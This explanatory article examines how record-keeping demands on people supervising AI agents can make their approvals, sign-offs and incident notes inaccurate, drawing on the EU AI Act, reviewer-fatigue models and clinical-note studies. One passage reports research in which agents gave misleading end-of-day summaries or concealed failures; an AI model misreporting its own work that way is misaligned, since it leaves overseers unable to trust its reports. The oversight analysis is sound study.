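# How much record-keeping human oversight of AI agents can demand before the records become inaccurate

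## The records that people must make when they supervise AI agents

An AI agent is software that carries out a task in many steps and chooses most of those steps without a person's direction. People oversee agents by watching what they do, approving or refusing particular actions, checking finished work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This oversight produces records, which an organisation may need to trace a mistake to its source or to satisfy a regulator that a person was in charge. Some developers also train later models on these records. All these uses depend on accurate records, but people make many of them by hand, in time they could have spent checking the agents' work. Past some point, requiring more records may make them less accurate.

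Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text and produces text in reply. An agent's basic loop is to plan a step, act with the available tools, observe the outcome and repeat, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. Software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model. The harness can also contain approval checkpoints, where the loop stops until a person answers.

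### One agent's working day

The following example and its numbers are invented. A recruitment department runs an agent that reads job applications, ranks the applicants, drafts letters and books interviews. One recruiter supervises the agent alongside her other work.

The software keeps a machine log, adding a line for each file the agent opens, each tool it uses and each message it sends. By evening the log has thousands of lines. The supervisor has to make the rest of the day's records herself. The agent stops 120 times with a permission prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse one action, such as sending a batch of emails or deleting duplicate applications. She allows 112, refuses 8 and types a reason for each refusal. In the afternoon she signs off three shortlists, stating on the record that she has checked and accepted them. She also writes an incident note about a letter that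 went to the wrong applicant, and rates a dozen drafts with a thumbs up or down.

| Record | What it takes from the person | Possible later use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Machine log | Nothing at the time | Examples of how tasks went |
| Answer to a permission prompt | A look at the action and a decision, often in seconds | Evidence that an action was acceptable or not |
| Sign-off on finished work | A full read of the output | Evidence of success |
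| Reason for a refusal | A decision and a sentence of writing | A correction to learn from |
| Incident note | A reconstruction of events from memory and the log | Rarely direct; more often a source of new tests |
| Rating | A quick judgement of quality | Direct feedback, often the main purpose of the rating |

Whether a developer trains on these records depends on its contracts and settings, but the overlap between oversight and training has a history. In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace the phrase "human in the loop" to separate traditions. In aviation the human was there to prevent harm, in debates on autonomous weapons to authorise consequential acts, and in machine learning to supply feedback for training. The person who supervises an agent now does all three with the same click. She is usually also the agent's user,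 so she wants the shortlists finished by five o'clock but is supposed to delay them if they need checking. Mitchell and colleagues connect this double role with approval fatigue, the decline in attention to each request as requests accumulate, and warn that careless approvals can enter later training as evidence of success.

The table leaves out the summary that the agent may write at the end of the day of what it did. This summary is far less trustworthy than a machine log, although software also produces it without any effort from the recruiter. The harness records events as they occur, whereas the model writes the summary afterwards, and Mitchell and colleagues point to research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their own behaviour or concealed failures. They recommend that auditors check such summaries against the raw logs. A recruiter who signs after reading only the summary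 is vouching for the agent's account without having checked it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed legal rules on these records. Its heaviest duties apply to two groups of "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and parts of policing. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The recruiter's agent would fall under Annex III. An agent that edits a company's website code would usually fall under neither, so much everyday agent supervision is outside these rules.

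Article 12, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires that a high-risk system technically allow for the automatic recording of events over its whole lifetime. The logs have to help people spot situations where the system presents a risk, follow how it performs after sale and monitor it in use. Article 19 obliges the provider (roughly, the company that develops the system) to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 26 puts a matching duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Logging takes no time from the person at the screen, such as the recruiter, while she works, though somebody may have to read the logs after an accident and somebody has to pay for storage.

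The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, is mostly a rule about design. The provider must deliver a system that enables the people in charge to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The system must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The oversight measures should match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The article contains no general duty for supervisors to keep records when they do any of this.

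The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system in line with its instructions. If deployers have reason to think that the system presents a risk, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use. They must also report serious incidents immediately. These reports are human-generated records, meaning entries that depend on a person's attention or judgement, but a deployer may need to write few of them.

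The Act is more demanding about remote biometric identification. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, defines such a system as one that identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The standard example is identifying a face in camera footage. Article 14 forbids the deployer to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Article 12 requires the log to identify those people and record the times of use, the database and the input that led to the match. National or EU law can lift the two-person rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the most likely uses. For searches of earlier footage, Article 26 also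 requires the police file to document every use and deployers to report annually to the authorities.

The two-person rule adds almost no paperwork, because Recital 73 of the Act accepts automatic log entries as a sufficient record of the two verifications. The recital, which is part of the explanatory preamble (the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the text), also lets the system's own operator count as one of the two people and warns against "unnecessary burden". But the log can hold two names and two times even if neither person studied the face. The word "separately" also doesn't clearly require an independent check, in which the second person decides without knowing the first person's answer. An officer who sees a colleague's confirmation on the screen and adds her own may well satisfy the wording.

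None of these duties applies yet. They were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. The Digital Omnibus, or in full the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The legislators' reasons were late technical standards, late national authorities and the extra cost of going ahead without them. They left the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 alone but changed how far some of it reaches:

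- A system already on the market before the start date stays outside the rules unless its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.
- For Annex I products, the Commission may limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where sector law gives equivalent protection. That takes in logging, oversight design and providers' log retention. Deployers' duties under Article 26 are not on the list.

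So the Act by itself gives the recruiter very little to write. The burden comes when her employer has to show that oversight took place. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, dismisses the organisational chart that many companies would offer as proof and lists better evidence: a named reviewer, decision authority, an intervention trigger, an escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. A company writes most of this once and updates it now and then. But a nervous compliance department can easily go further and ask for a signature on every output and a typed reason for every approval, and nothing in the four articles prevents this.

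*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that standard logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many serious failures come from confusion over roles, delegation and the exercise of oversight. To address this, it proposes recording a minimum trace of the interaction. The diagnosis seems right, but the work this adds for a reviewer depends on who or what produces the trace. Software can record which documents she opened and for how long without taking any of her time, but only she can give an account of her thinking.

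### Singapore's guidance for agents

The AI Act's oversight article assumes a system that gives an output and a person who accepts or overrides it. Singapore has published guidance specifically for agents. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement from the country's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), describes the framework as the world's first comprehensive guide for enterprises on deploying agents responsibly. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority developed the framework, and the minister launched it in Davos on 22 January 2026. The measures it recommends are not legally binding.

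FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new model ai governance framework for agentic AI* reports two recommendations that directly affect records. Organisations should limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before deployment, and they should define "significant checkpoints" that need human approval. An agent without access to the payroll never has to request approval to change it, so these limits reduce the number of requests people must answer. The word "significant" also implies that some actions can go ahead without a person's approval, and it leaves the organisation to decide which. For the checkpoints that remain, Fintech News Singapore lists automation bias among the risks the Singapore authority identifies, specifically too much trust in a system that has worked well so far.

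### Accuracy and burden

Record accuracy is how closely a record matches what a person did, saw or judged. This is easier to picture for an incident note than for an approval. The entry "approved, 14:02" is always true of the click, but readers also take it to mean that someone looked at the action and found it acceptable, which can be false.

An accurate record can still document a bad decision. If the recruiter studies a batch of emails, misses a subtle error and approves the batch, her record of the review is accurate even though her decision is wrong. If she approves a harmless batch without reading it, the decision is fine but the record is misleading. Experiments on oversight often measure the catch rate, which is the share of dangerous or wrong items that a reviewer refuses or flags. The catch rate is good evidence about decisions but only indirect evidence about records, because a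 low rate could come from reviewers who aren't looking or from reviewers who look carefully at something too difficult for them.

Documentation burden is the time and effort that required records take, relative to the time available. As a rough formula:

burden = (number of records × time for an honest entry, added up over all kinds of record) ÷ time available

Say the recruiter has 100 minutes a day for the agent. At 20 seconds each, 120 prompts take 40 minutes. Three sign-offs at 12 minutes each take 36 minutes, eight typed reasons take 8, the incident note takes 10 and the ratings take 1. The total is 95 minutes, a burden of 0.95, so she barely has enough time. Then her employer requires a typed reason for approvals too. At 30 seconds each, 112 more reasons add 56 minutes and raise the burden to 1.51. She can't do all of it honestly in the time she has, so she must work late, let the prompts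 pile up, or spend less time on each entry.

The formula uses the time an honest entry takes because a dishonest one takes almost none. If the recruiter clicks "allow" after one second, the 120 prompts take 2 minutes instead of 40, and the list of approvals is the same. A typed reason is harder to fake than a click until she has a stock phrase to paste.

Some proposed remedies for approval fatigue therefore have a drawback, because they add to the records a reviewer must make. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, which guards against anchoring and leaves an audit trail. They also suggest asking reviewers short questions at high-stakes moments, such as what assumption an approval rests on. Both ideas draw on earlier research into how people work with automated advice. The paper also proposes ways to reduce the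 reviewer's load, which include setting limits in advance on what an agent may do alone, automating checks that need no judgement, and reviewing related actions in one batch. It doesn't test the combination on people who supervise agents, so it doesn't show how many added questions a reviewer can answer before the answers become rote.

### Four ways a record can fail

The simplest failure is leaving an incident out of the record. The recruiter notices that the agent has opened an applicant's private social media profile and means to write it up, but never does. The record contains nothing false, but anyone who later uses it to count incidents will count too few.

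An unsupported entry is a recorded act or finding that a recording or an observer does not confirm. The recruiter wrote in her note that she compared all the references with the applications, but the log recorded her opening only two of them. Forms encourage such entries when they insert templated text, because a single keystroke can add a full sentence describing a thorough check. The entry is called "unsupported" rather than "false" because she may have read the other references on paper, which the log could not capture.

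A different problem arises when people copy an old entry that no longer applies. On Monday the recruiter refuses a batch of emails and writes that the recipient list contains people who have withdrawn. On Thursday she refuses another batch because of its wording, but pastes in Monday's reason. If the developer trains the model on refusal reasons, the model will be trained on the wrong reason for Thursday's refusal.

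The last type is the signature without a check, where a person signs off on work without looking at it. It could be classed as an unsupported entry, but it is treated separately here because it contains so little that other evidence could contradict. A recording can contradict a note's specific findings at many points, but only evidence about the signer's attention can contradict a bare signature, and most workplaces don't collect any. Mitchell and colleagues list ways to collect it: track whether review time falls while the approval rate holds steady, or plant known errors in the agent's output and see whether the reviewer catches them. They acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without doing the job any better.

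None of the four needs a dishonest person. A conscientious recruiter with a burden of 1.51 could commit all of them before lunch.

### Why medicine is a useful comparison

People have supervised AI agents at scale for only a short time, and few studies have compared their records with what they did. Medicine has more of this evidence. Clinicians have had to write notes, sign orders and tick off safety checks for decades, and researchers have compared this paperwork with recordings of consultations and observations on wards. Such comparisons are rare in other fields. Specialists in oversight already draw on medical research. One measure that Mitchell and colleagues propose, the shift in acceptance rates as people tire, comes from a 2017 study by Jessica Ancker and colleagues of clinicians who faced repeated computer alerts.

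A doctor's visit note mostly describes what the doctor did, whereas a supervisor's entry describes her judgement of agent actions that the machine log already records. The visit note is therefore reasonably comparable to an incident note or a written reason, but much less so to an approval. Approvals are more like a doctor's response to an on-screen drug warning, which the doctor accepts or dismisses, or the signature of a second nurse who is supposed to have checked a dose.

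Clinicians and the recruiter also have different motives when they keep records. In the United States especially, a clinician's note supports the bill, and a fuller note can justify a higher one. The note is also the first thing a lawyer will ask for after a bad outcome. Clinicians therefore have reasons to record more work than they did, whatever their workload, so some of the unsupported entries in medical notes have little to do with burden. The recruiter earns nothing extra for a longer record. She is tempted to work quickly, though her employer's worries about liability may affect the forms she has to complete.

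Clinicians are also trained professionals who can lose a licence over a false entry, while many people who supervise agents have no training in it and no licence to lose. A doctor may have a quarter of an hour with a patient and one note to write about it, while the recruiter has 20 seconds for each prompt. These two differences suggest that agent supervisors would keep worse records than doctors under the same pressure, but the billing motive suggests the opposite. There is no good way to tell in advance how these effects balance, so a hospital's error rate can't be used to predict the rate in an office where people supervise agents. A finding about whether accuracy falls when the required records grow, and recovers when someone cuts them back, would transfer better.

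## Models of a reviewer with limited attention

A recruiter with a burden of 1.51 has to cut something. Economists and computer scientists have modelled what people in her position cut, and their models imply different errors in the records.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats a supervisor's attention as a supply that every request uses up. The setting is a coding agent with a guard, a program that gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold run at once, and the rest wait for a person. Turan set the cost of letting a forbidden action run at 50, against 1 for bothering the reviewer with a safe one. With those costs and a reviewer who never errs, the cheapest policy was to ask about almost everything. Turan then replaced the perfect reviewer with one who tires:

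r(l) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, l − C))

Here l is the number of reviews so far, including the current one, r(l) is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action at review l, and C is the reviewer's capacity. Turan set the slope at 0.02 and the floor, r_min, at 0.2. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request. Her chance of catching one then falls by two percentage points with each request until the 65th, when it reaches the floor of one in five and stays there. The recruiter, with 120 prompts a day, would review almost half of them at the floor.

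Turan ran this simulated reviewer on 125 hand-labelled actions, such as installing a package or deploying code. When the guard sent every action to a reviewer with a capacity of C = 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. At the best threshold, the guard sent 64% of actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through, counting both those the guard let run and those the reviewer missed. With C = 50, the best threshold sent 72% of actions, and 22% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 39% when the guard sent everything.

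Turan claims only that safety falls once the number of requests passes some point. The percentages themselves aren't forecasts, because Turan deliberately chose hard cases, so two thirds of the actions in the set count as dangerous, and the guard was bad at telling these from the safe ones. The labels are also one person's judgement. When Turan had a language model label the same actions in three personas, the "pragmatic" one called 87 safe and the "cautious" one only 45. A sensible reviewer might therefore have allowed some of the "dangerous" actions on purpose.

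### A worked example

This example has 100 actions, of which 10 are dangerous and evenly spread, and keeps C = 25, a slope of 0.02 and a floor of 0.2. If the guard sends all 100 to the reviewer, the first 25 reviews each have a reliability of 1. Reliability then falls from 0.98 to 0.20 over the next 40 reviews, which contribute 23.6 to the total, and the last 35 contribute 7. The total is 55.6, so the mean reliability is 0.556 and the reviewer catches about 5.6 of the 10 dangerous actions.

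Now suppose a good filter sends the reviewer only 30 actions, 9 of them dangerous. Only the last five reviews exceed her capacity, and her mean reliability is 0.99, so she catches about 8.9 of the 9 on average. The filter misses one dangerous action, and fatigue makes her miss about 0.1 more.

| What the reviewer sees | Dangerous actions among them | Mean reliability | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 10 | 0.556 | 5.6 |
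| 30 from a good filter | 9 | 0.99 | 8.9 |
| 30 from a poor filter | 5 | 0.99 | 5.0 |
| 30 at random | 3 | 0.99 | 3.0 |

The poor filter reverses the result. Sending only 30 requests beats sending everything only if those 30 include at least 6 of the dangerous actions, twice what chance would give. If the filter is no better than chance, the reviewer always catches more when she sees more requests, because her catch rate never falls below one dangerous action in five. The formula therefore supports cutting requests only where something other than the reviewer can already identify fairly well which actions matter.

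The order of the requests also matters. If the reviewer sees all 100 but starts with the 30 the good filter selected, she catches the same 8.9 dangerous requests and has a 37% chance of catching the one the filter missed, for a total of about 9.3. In this model, extra requests reduce the number she catches only when they come before the dangerous ones. An agent in the middle of a task can't usually wait for someone to sort its requests by risk, but a reviewer who signs off a day's finished work could sort it first.

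Turan's model applies to records only if the tired reviewer misses danger because she has stopped looking, not because she looks and judges badly. If she has stopped looking, about 44 of the 100 entries in the first row record a review that didn't happen, and nobody can tell which 44. The good filter leaves 30 human entries, nearly all of them genuine, and 70 lines in the machine log that are not presented as human reviews.

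### Is the decline real?

Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. They work on "learning to defer", in which software decides, case by case, whether an AI system or a human expert should classify an image. Earlier methods mostly assumed that the expert was equally accurate all day. Zhang and colleagues' system, FALCON, keeps a count of the cases it has sent to the expert, and assumes that her accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve:

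accuracy = base + (peak − base) ÷ (1 + exp[k × (cases so far − midpoint)])

The decline starts slowly, is fastest around the midpoint, and levels off near the base; k sets its steepness. Cases that go to the AI don't add to the count. FALCON therefore learns to account for the harm each referral does to later ones, and to reserve the expert for cases where she helps most.

The benefit of allowing for fatigue depends on how fast people tire. On a standard collection of small photographs, with simulated experts who tired quickly, FALCON scored 72.4 on a measure of accuracy across different divisions of labour, against 67.4 for the best competing method. With experts who stayed above 80% accuracy, the gap was under one point.

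But both papers assume the decline. Zhang and colleagues did compare their curves with a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls (calling a woman back for further tests) fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. They acknowledge that the rest of their evaluation uses simulated people and that their model assumes every case tires the expert equally, however hard it is. Turan says the formula's shape is assumed and not fitted to people. Other researchers have measured a fall in catch rate over a session of agent approvals, but Turan's slope, floor and capacities don't come from such data. The model shows what follows if reviewers tire in this way, but it isn't evidence that they do.

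Some of the best evidence against a universal decline comes from reading mammograms, the job that Zhang and colleagues chose for their comparison. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women in England. The rate of cancer detection did not fall, even when an expert had read the mammograms of as many as 200 women since their last break. The experts sped up from about 74 seconds per woman to 55, and the share of women they called back dropped from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because there were fewer false alarms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the experts probably became more reluctant to call a woman back, but no worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. An earlier Norwegian study found a similar shift but also a small loss of detected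 cancers, about 5% over the first 100 cases.

These readers set their own pace and took breaks when they liked. The recruiter has less control, because every unanswered prompt delays the agent. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also cite a study of 22 airport baggage screeners whose performance declined over time only when the workload was high, not when it was low or medium. A capacity limit would produce roughly this pattern, though the sample was small.

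*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a stricter test on 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line. The researchers fixed their analysis before they saw the data. Each afternoon, nurses finishing a morning shift took calls from the same pool as colleagues who had just started. The first group had already handled about 26 calls, and the second about 4. If tired people avoid the effort of gathering information, the morning nurses should have fallen back on their usual urgency rating more often, or rated cases as more urgent to be safe. They did neither, and a comparison of calls before and after breaks also showed no effect. In each main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

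This result counts against the view that fatigue degrades all expert judgement, but it doesn't refute Turan's formula. If C = 25, the formula predicts that a nurse's judgement has only just begun to decline by her 26th call. Andersson and colleagues also measured which ratings nurses chose, not whether the ratings were right. A call typically lasts almost seven minutes, while a prompt takes seconds, so there is no reason to expect the same C in both jobs. But being able to choose a different C for each job weakens the formula as much as it defends it, because almost any result will fit until someone measures C for the job in question.

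### A reviewer who chooses what to skip

Tiredness isn't the only reason to look less carefully. In *Queue & AI* (2026) the reviewer glances at each AI draft, estimates how likely it is to contain an error, and decides how long to check it while other tasks wait. Her best checking time is:

time = (1/κ) × max(0, ln(κKπ ÷ θ))

π is her estimate after the glance, K the cost of an error that escapes, κ the effectiveness of checking, and θ the cost that each minute of her time imposes on the rest of the queue. Say κ is 1 per minute and K is 100. With a short queue (θ = 1), a draft with a 20% chance of error gets 3 minutes and one with a 3% chance gets 1.1. When the queue grows and θ rises to 4, the suspicious draft still gets 1.6 minutes. The 3% draft gets none at all.

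This reviewer is using scarce time as well as she can, and she reasonably skips the 3% draft. But if a rule makes her sign for every draft, she has to sign falsely that she checked that one. Under this model, a universal sign-off rule produces inaccurate records even from a fresh and competent reviewer. Most of those records will be attached to work that turns out to be fine, so an auditor who looks only at failures would find few of them.

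### Crying wolf

Records can also become useless even when every one is honest. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) analyses banks' reports of suspected money laundering. A bank sees an imperfect signal about each transaction and decides whether to file a report. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and uses that to decide how hard to investigate. It fines the bank for failing to report laundering, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

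Some invented numbers show how this goes wrong. Suppose 10% of transactions are laundering and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. If the bank reports only transactions with a bad signal, half of the reported ones are laundering and only 1.2% of the rest. A report is then very informative. But the bank is never quite sure about the rest, and it will report one of those too whenever

fine × chance that it is laundering × chance that investigators find out > cost of filing

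With a filing cost of $100 and a 20% chance of discovery, the bank reports every transaction once the fine exceeds $41,000. A reported transaction then has the same 10% chance of involving laundering as one picked at random, so the government learns nothing from the report. Very low fines also fail, because the bank stops monitoring. Takáts concludes that as fines increase, successful prosecutions first rise and then fall back to their starting level.

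Takáts compares the model with American data. Reports from deposit-taking banks grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, as fines rose steeply. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. This fits the model, but prosecutors' priorities may also have changed in those years. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections. It found that inspections increased high-quality reports as well as low-quality ones, so pressure to report doesn't necessarily make reports worse. Both findings can be right if Italian banks were still on the rising part of the curve, where more pressure produces more useful reports.

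The same incentive to over-report exists in agent supervision. If the recruiter's employer disciplines people for failing to write up incidents, but never for trivial write-ups, she has reason to record every oddity. The agent's developer may also be in the bank's position, because it takes the blame if the agent does damage without asking and loses little from a needless prompt. Takáts proposes lower fines and a fee for each report, so that the sender bears some of the harm of diluting the other reports. A daily limit on an agent's prompts would work much like the fee.

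### Effort goes where the measurement is

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argue in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that so many jobs pay a fixed wage, rather than rewarding results, because most jobs contain several tasks and employers can measure only some of them. In their example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which no test measures, and drill what the test covers instead. They also cite a South Carolina teacher who gave her students the answers to a state test to improve her performance rating.

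Suppose a worker divides her effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and an hour of either is equally tiring. She will do both only if an extra hour on each brings her the same reward. The employer can't reward the unmeasured task, so any bonus for the measured one leads her to put all her effort into it. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that where the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract has no bonus at all, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. They assume that people will do a fair amount of work without a bonus and can move effort freely between the tasks. If doing one task makes the other easier, rewarding the measured one does less harm and can even help.

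Record-keeping is the measured task in the recruiter's job, because anyone can count missing reasons but nobody can see how carefully she read. After her employer required reasons for approvals, the writing and rating took 75 minutes a day. If she completes all of it within her 100 minutes, she has 25 left for reading prompts and shortlists, which takes 76 when done honestly. The file would look better than before the rule, but about two thirds of the reading would be gone. Writing a reason may make her think about the action, however, in which case the two tasks help each other and the loss is smaller.

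Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest remedying this by giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. For agent supervision, that could mean having software or a clerk keep the records so that the reviewer only has to review.

### Which records should fail first

| Mechanism | Records that fail first | How they fail | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue past a capacity | Approvals and signatures late in a session, risky or not | No real check behind the entry | Fewer requests, or rest |
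| A long queue | Sign-offs on work that looks routine, at any hour | No real check behind the entry | A shorter queue, or no sign-off on low-risk work |
| Crying wolf | Incident notes and other optional flags | True entries, too many to be informative | Milder penalties for omissions, a price on needless reports |
| Effort moving to measured tasks | Entries that someone counts but nobody verifies | Complete forms with unsupported content | Verifying content, or no longer counting entries |

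Several of these mechanisms could operate in the same office, but each should produce a different pattern in the data. Only fatigue makes a reviewer's first entries of the day reliably better than her last when the queue and the work stay the same. A test for fatigue has to measure wrongly refused actions as well as the catch rate, because the English mammogram readers flagged fewer women without getting worse at the job. The crying-wolf model predicts that the number of reports will jump after penalties rise and that a smaller share of them will be serious. It also predicts few omissions, whereas an overloaded recruiter who isn't afraid of penalties should leave incidents out.

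If reviewers are shifting their effort to the tasks that are measured, errors should appear from the first entry of the day and cluster in the fields that nobody verifies. Reducing the number of entries might then help little unless the employer also stops treating a complete form as proof of a check. Medical notes are a good place to look for this pattern because an insurer can read the note but usually can't observe the visit.

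## Clinical notes compared with recordings of the visit

To measure how accurate a medical note is, a researcher needs to know what happened in the room. Some researchers sit in on visits, some record them, and some send an actor who poses as a patient. They can then work out two different rates:

support = recorded items that the observation confirms ÷ all recorded items

completeness = observed items that appear in the note ÷ all observed items

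If a doctor writes one true sentence about a visit, the recording supports the whole note, but the note leaves out most of what happened. A doctor who ticks every box on the form leaves out little but records things the recording doesn't support. Most studies focus on either support or completeness, so "54% accurate" in one study can't be compared with "68% accurate" in another.

These studies can show how inaccurate notes are and which parts are worst. But none of them varied how much clinicians had to write, so they can't show that shorter notes would have been more accurate.

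### Nine doctors in two emergency departments

The most detailed evidence on support comes from Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*. They followed emergency medicine residents, who are licensed doctors still training in their specialty, at two American teaching hospitals. They told the doctors it was a time-motion study of how they questioned and examined patients. They did not mention the notes, because doctors who knew their notes were being checked might have written them more carefully. When the researchers revealed the real purpose at the end, three of the twelve doctors withdrew, leaving nine doctors and 180 patient encounters.

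Trained observers, most of them undergraduates, shadowed the doctors and ticked off each step of the physical examination on a standard form. Two audio recorders in the room captured the conversation. The people who coded the notes did not see the observations, and vice versa.

The researchers studied two parts of each note. The "review of systems" lists the symptoms the doctor asked about, grouped into 14 body systems such as the heart, the skin and the nervous system. The physical examination lists what the doctor looked at, felt or listened to. Doctors often fill both parts with text from templates.

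For the median patient, the doctor recorded asking about 14 body systems, and the audio supported 5. Across all notes, observation confirmed 755 of the 1,961 systems recorded (38.5%). The share was higher for the physical examination, where observation confirmed 760 of 1,429 recorded systems (53.2%). Berdahl and colleagues excluded 272 other examination entries from that count because they contained only statements like "respirations unlabored", which a doctor can write without doing anything an observer could see.

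The 38.5% depends heavily on how one sentence is counted. In 97 of the 177 notes with a usable review of systems, the doctor had written that all other systems were negative, meaning that the patient had no symptoms in any system the note didn't name. Berdahl and colleagues treated this as a statement that the doctor had asked about all 14 systems. When they counted only the systems that doctors had named, observation confirmed 707 of 1,304, or 54.2%. By subtraction, the sentence accounted for another 657 recorded systems, and observation confirmed 48 of those, about 7%.

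On a strict reading, the other 609 entries are all unsupported. But the researchers gave credit only for specific symptoms, and a doctor who asked "is anything else bothering you?" and heard "no" might think the sentence a fair summary. The 54.2% figure avoids this dispute because it covers only the systems doctors named individually, and almost half of those had no support. Doctors who used the sentence had discussed a median of 5 systems with the patient, against 4 for those who listed every system themselves, so the sentence made the record much longer with little extra questioning behind it.

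When a symptom could belong to several systems, the researchers favoured the doctors by assigning it in whatever way gave the most systems discussed and the fewest recorded. Other errors counted against the doctors. An undergraduate observer could miss a quick glance at the skin, and a doctor could go back to a patient without the observer. The supervising doctor, who signed the final note, could also edit it to reflect her own findings, which an observer may not have seen. Some unsupported entries therefore describe things that really happened. This matters more for the examination, where the median gap was 2.5 systems, than for the questions, where it was 9.

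### Unsupported entries and the patient's complaint

For a patient with stomach pain, an invented abdominal examination matters more than an invented ear examination, so Berdahl and colleagues sorted the examination entries by body region and by the patient's reason for the visit. Each cell below shows the number of unsupported entries out of all the entries doctors recorded.

| Reason for the visit | Ear, nose and throat examination | Heart and lung examination | Abdominal or genitourinary examination |
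|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, nose or throat | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Chest pain or breathlessness | 22 of 26 | 4 of 38 | 13 of 39 |
| Abdominal or genitourinary | 27 of 33 | 8 of 45 | 3 of 55 |

In the cells where the examination matches the complaint, 7 of 101 entries (7%) are unsupported, compared with 75 of 155 (48%) in the remaining cells. A colleague who reads one of these notes about a patient with stomach pain can mostly rely on the entry for the abdomen, but the entry for the ears is close to worthless. The overall figure of 53.2% does not show this difference.

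Doctors have little medical reason to record findings about the ears of a patient with stomach pain, but they may have had a financial one. In 1995 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the US agency that runs public health insurance for older people, began to tie payment to what doctors documented. Berdahl and colleagues took their list of examined body systems from the agency's rules. Entries in irrelevant fields help complete the form, and a wrong one is unlikely to harm the patient. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts errors in these fields because nobody checks them.

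However, the study doesn't prove that billing was the cause. Berdahl and colleagues did not collect the billing codes for the visits. A template that inserts a complete normal examination would also produce this pattern, even if the doctor never thought about the bill, because she would do the relevant part of the examination properly and leave the rest of the text unchanged. The researchers chose two hospitals partly to find out whether local billing pressure affected accuracy, but each doctor was about as accurate at one as at the other. The pressure may have been similar at both hospitals, or doctors may keep the same habits at both.

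The sorting also needs caution because nobody had validated this kind of relevance analysis before, several cells hold fewer than ten entries, and all nine doctors came from one training programme. Relevance also doesn't explain everything in the table. Entries for the heart and lungs were fairly reliable even for patients with other complaints (10 of 52 were unsupported), presumably because doctors listen to most people's chests anyway. Still, a few misclassified entries can't explain the difference between 3 of 55 and 27 of 33.

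At one hospital, scribes (assistants who write the note for the doctor) helped with 88 of the 90 encounters, and at the other they helped with none. Support for the review of systems was 36.7% with scribes and 40.1% without, and support for the examination was 53.6% with scribes and 52.8% without. If a shortage of writing time had caused most of the unsupported entries, using scribes should have prevented many of them. These figures don't support that explanation, although the study was too small to detect a modest effect and can't separate the effect of scribes from other differences between the hospitals.

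The evidence is mixed on whether AI systems write better clinical notes than people. *Accuracy and Safety of an AI Ambient Scribe* reports that in 49 encounters at a South African hospital, serious fabrications and omissions were at least five times as frequent in handwritten notes as in an AI system's. But The Hospitalist describes a comparison outside real clinics in which people's notes were better overall.

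### What clinicians leave out

Other researchers have started from the conversation and looked for it in the note, which brings omissions into view.

For *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (2024), Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues video-recorded 49 visits to 11 clinicians at five clinics for US military veterans. Two reviewers independently compared each note with a transcript of the visit, and a third settled disagreements.

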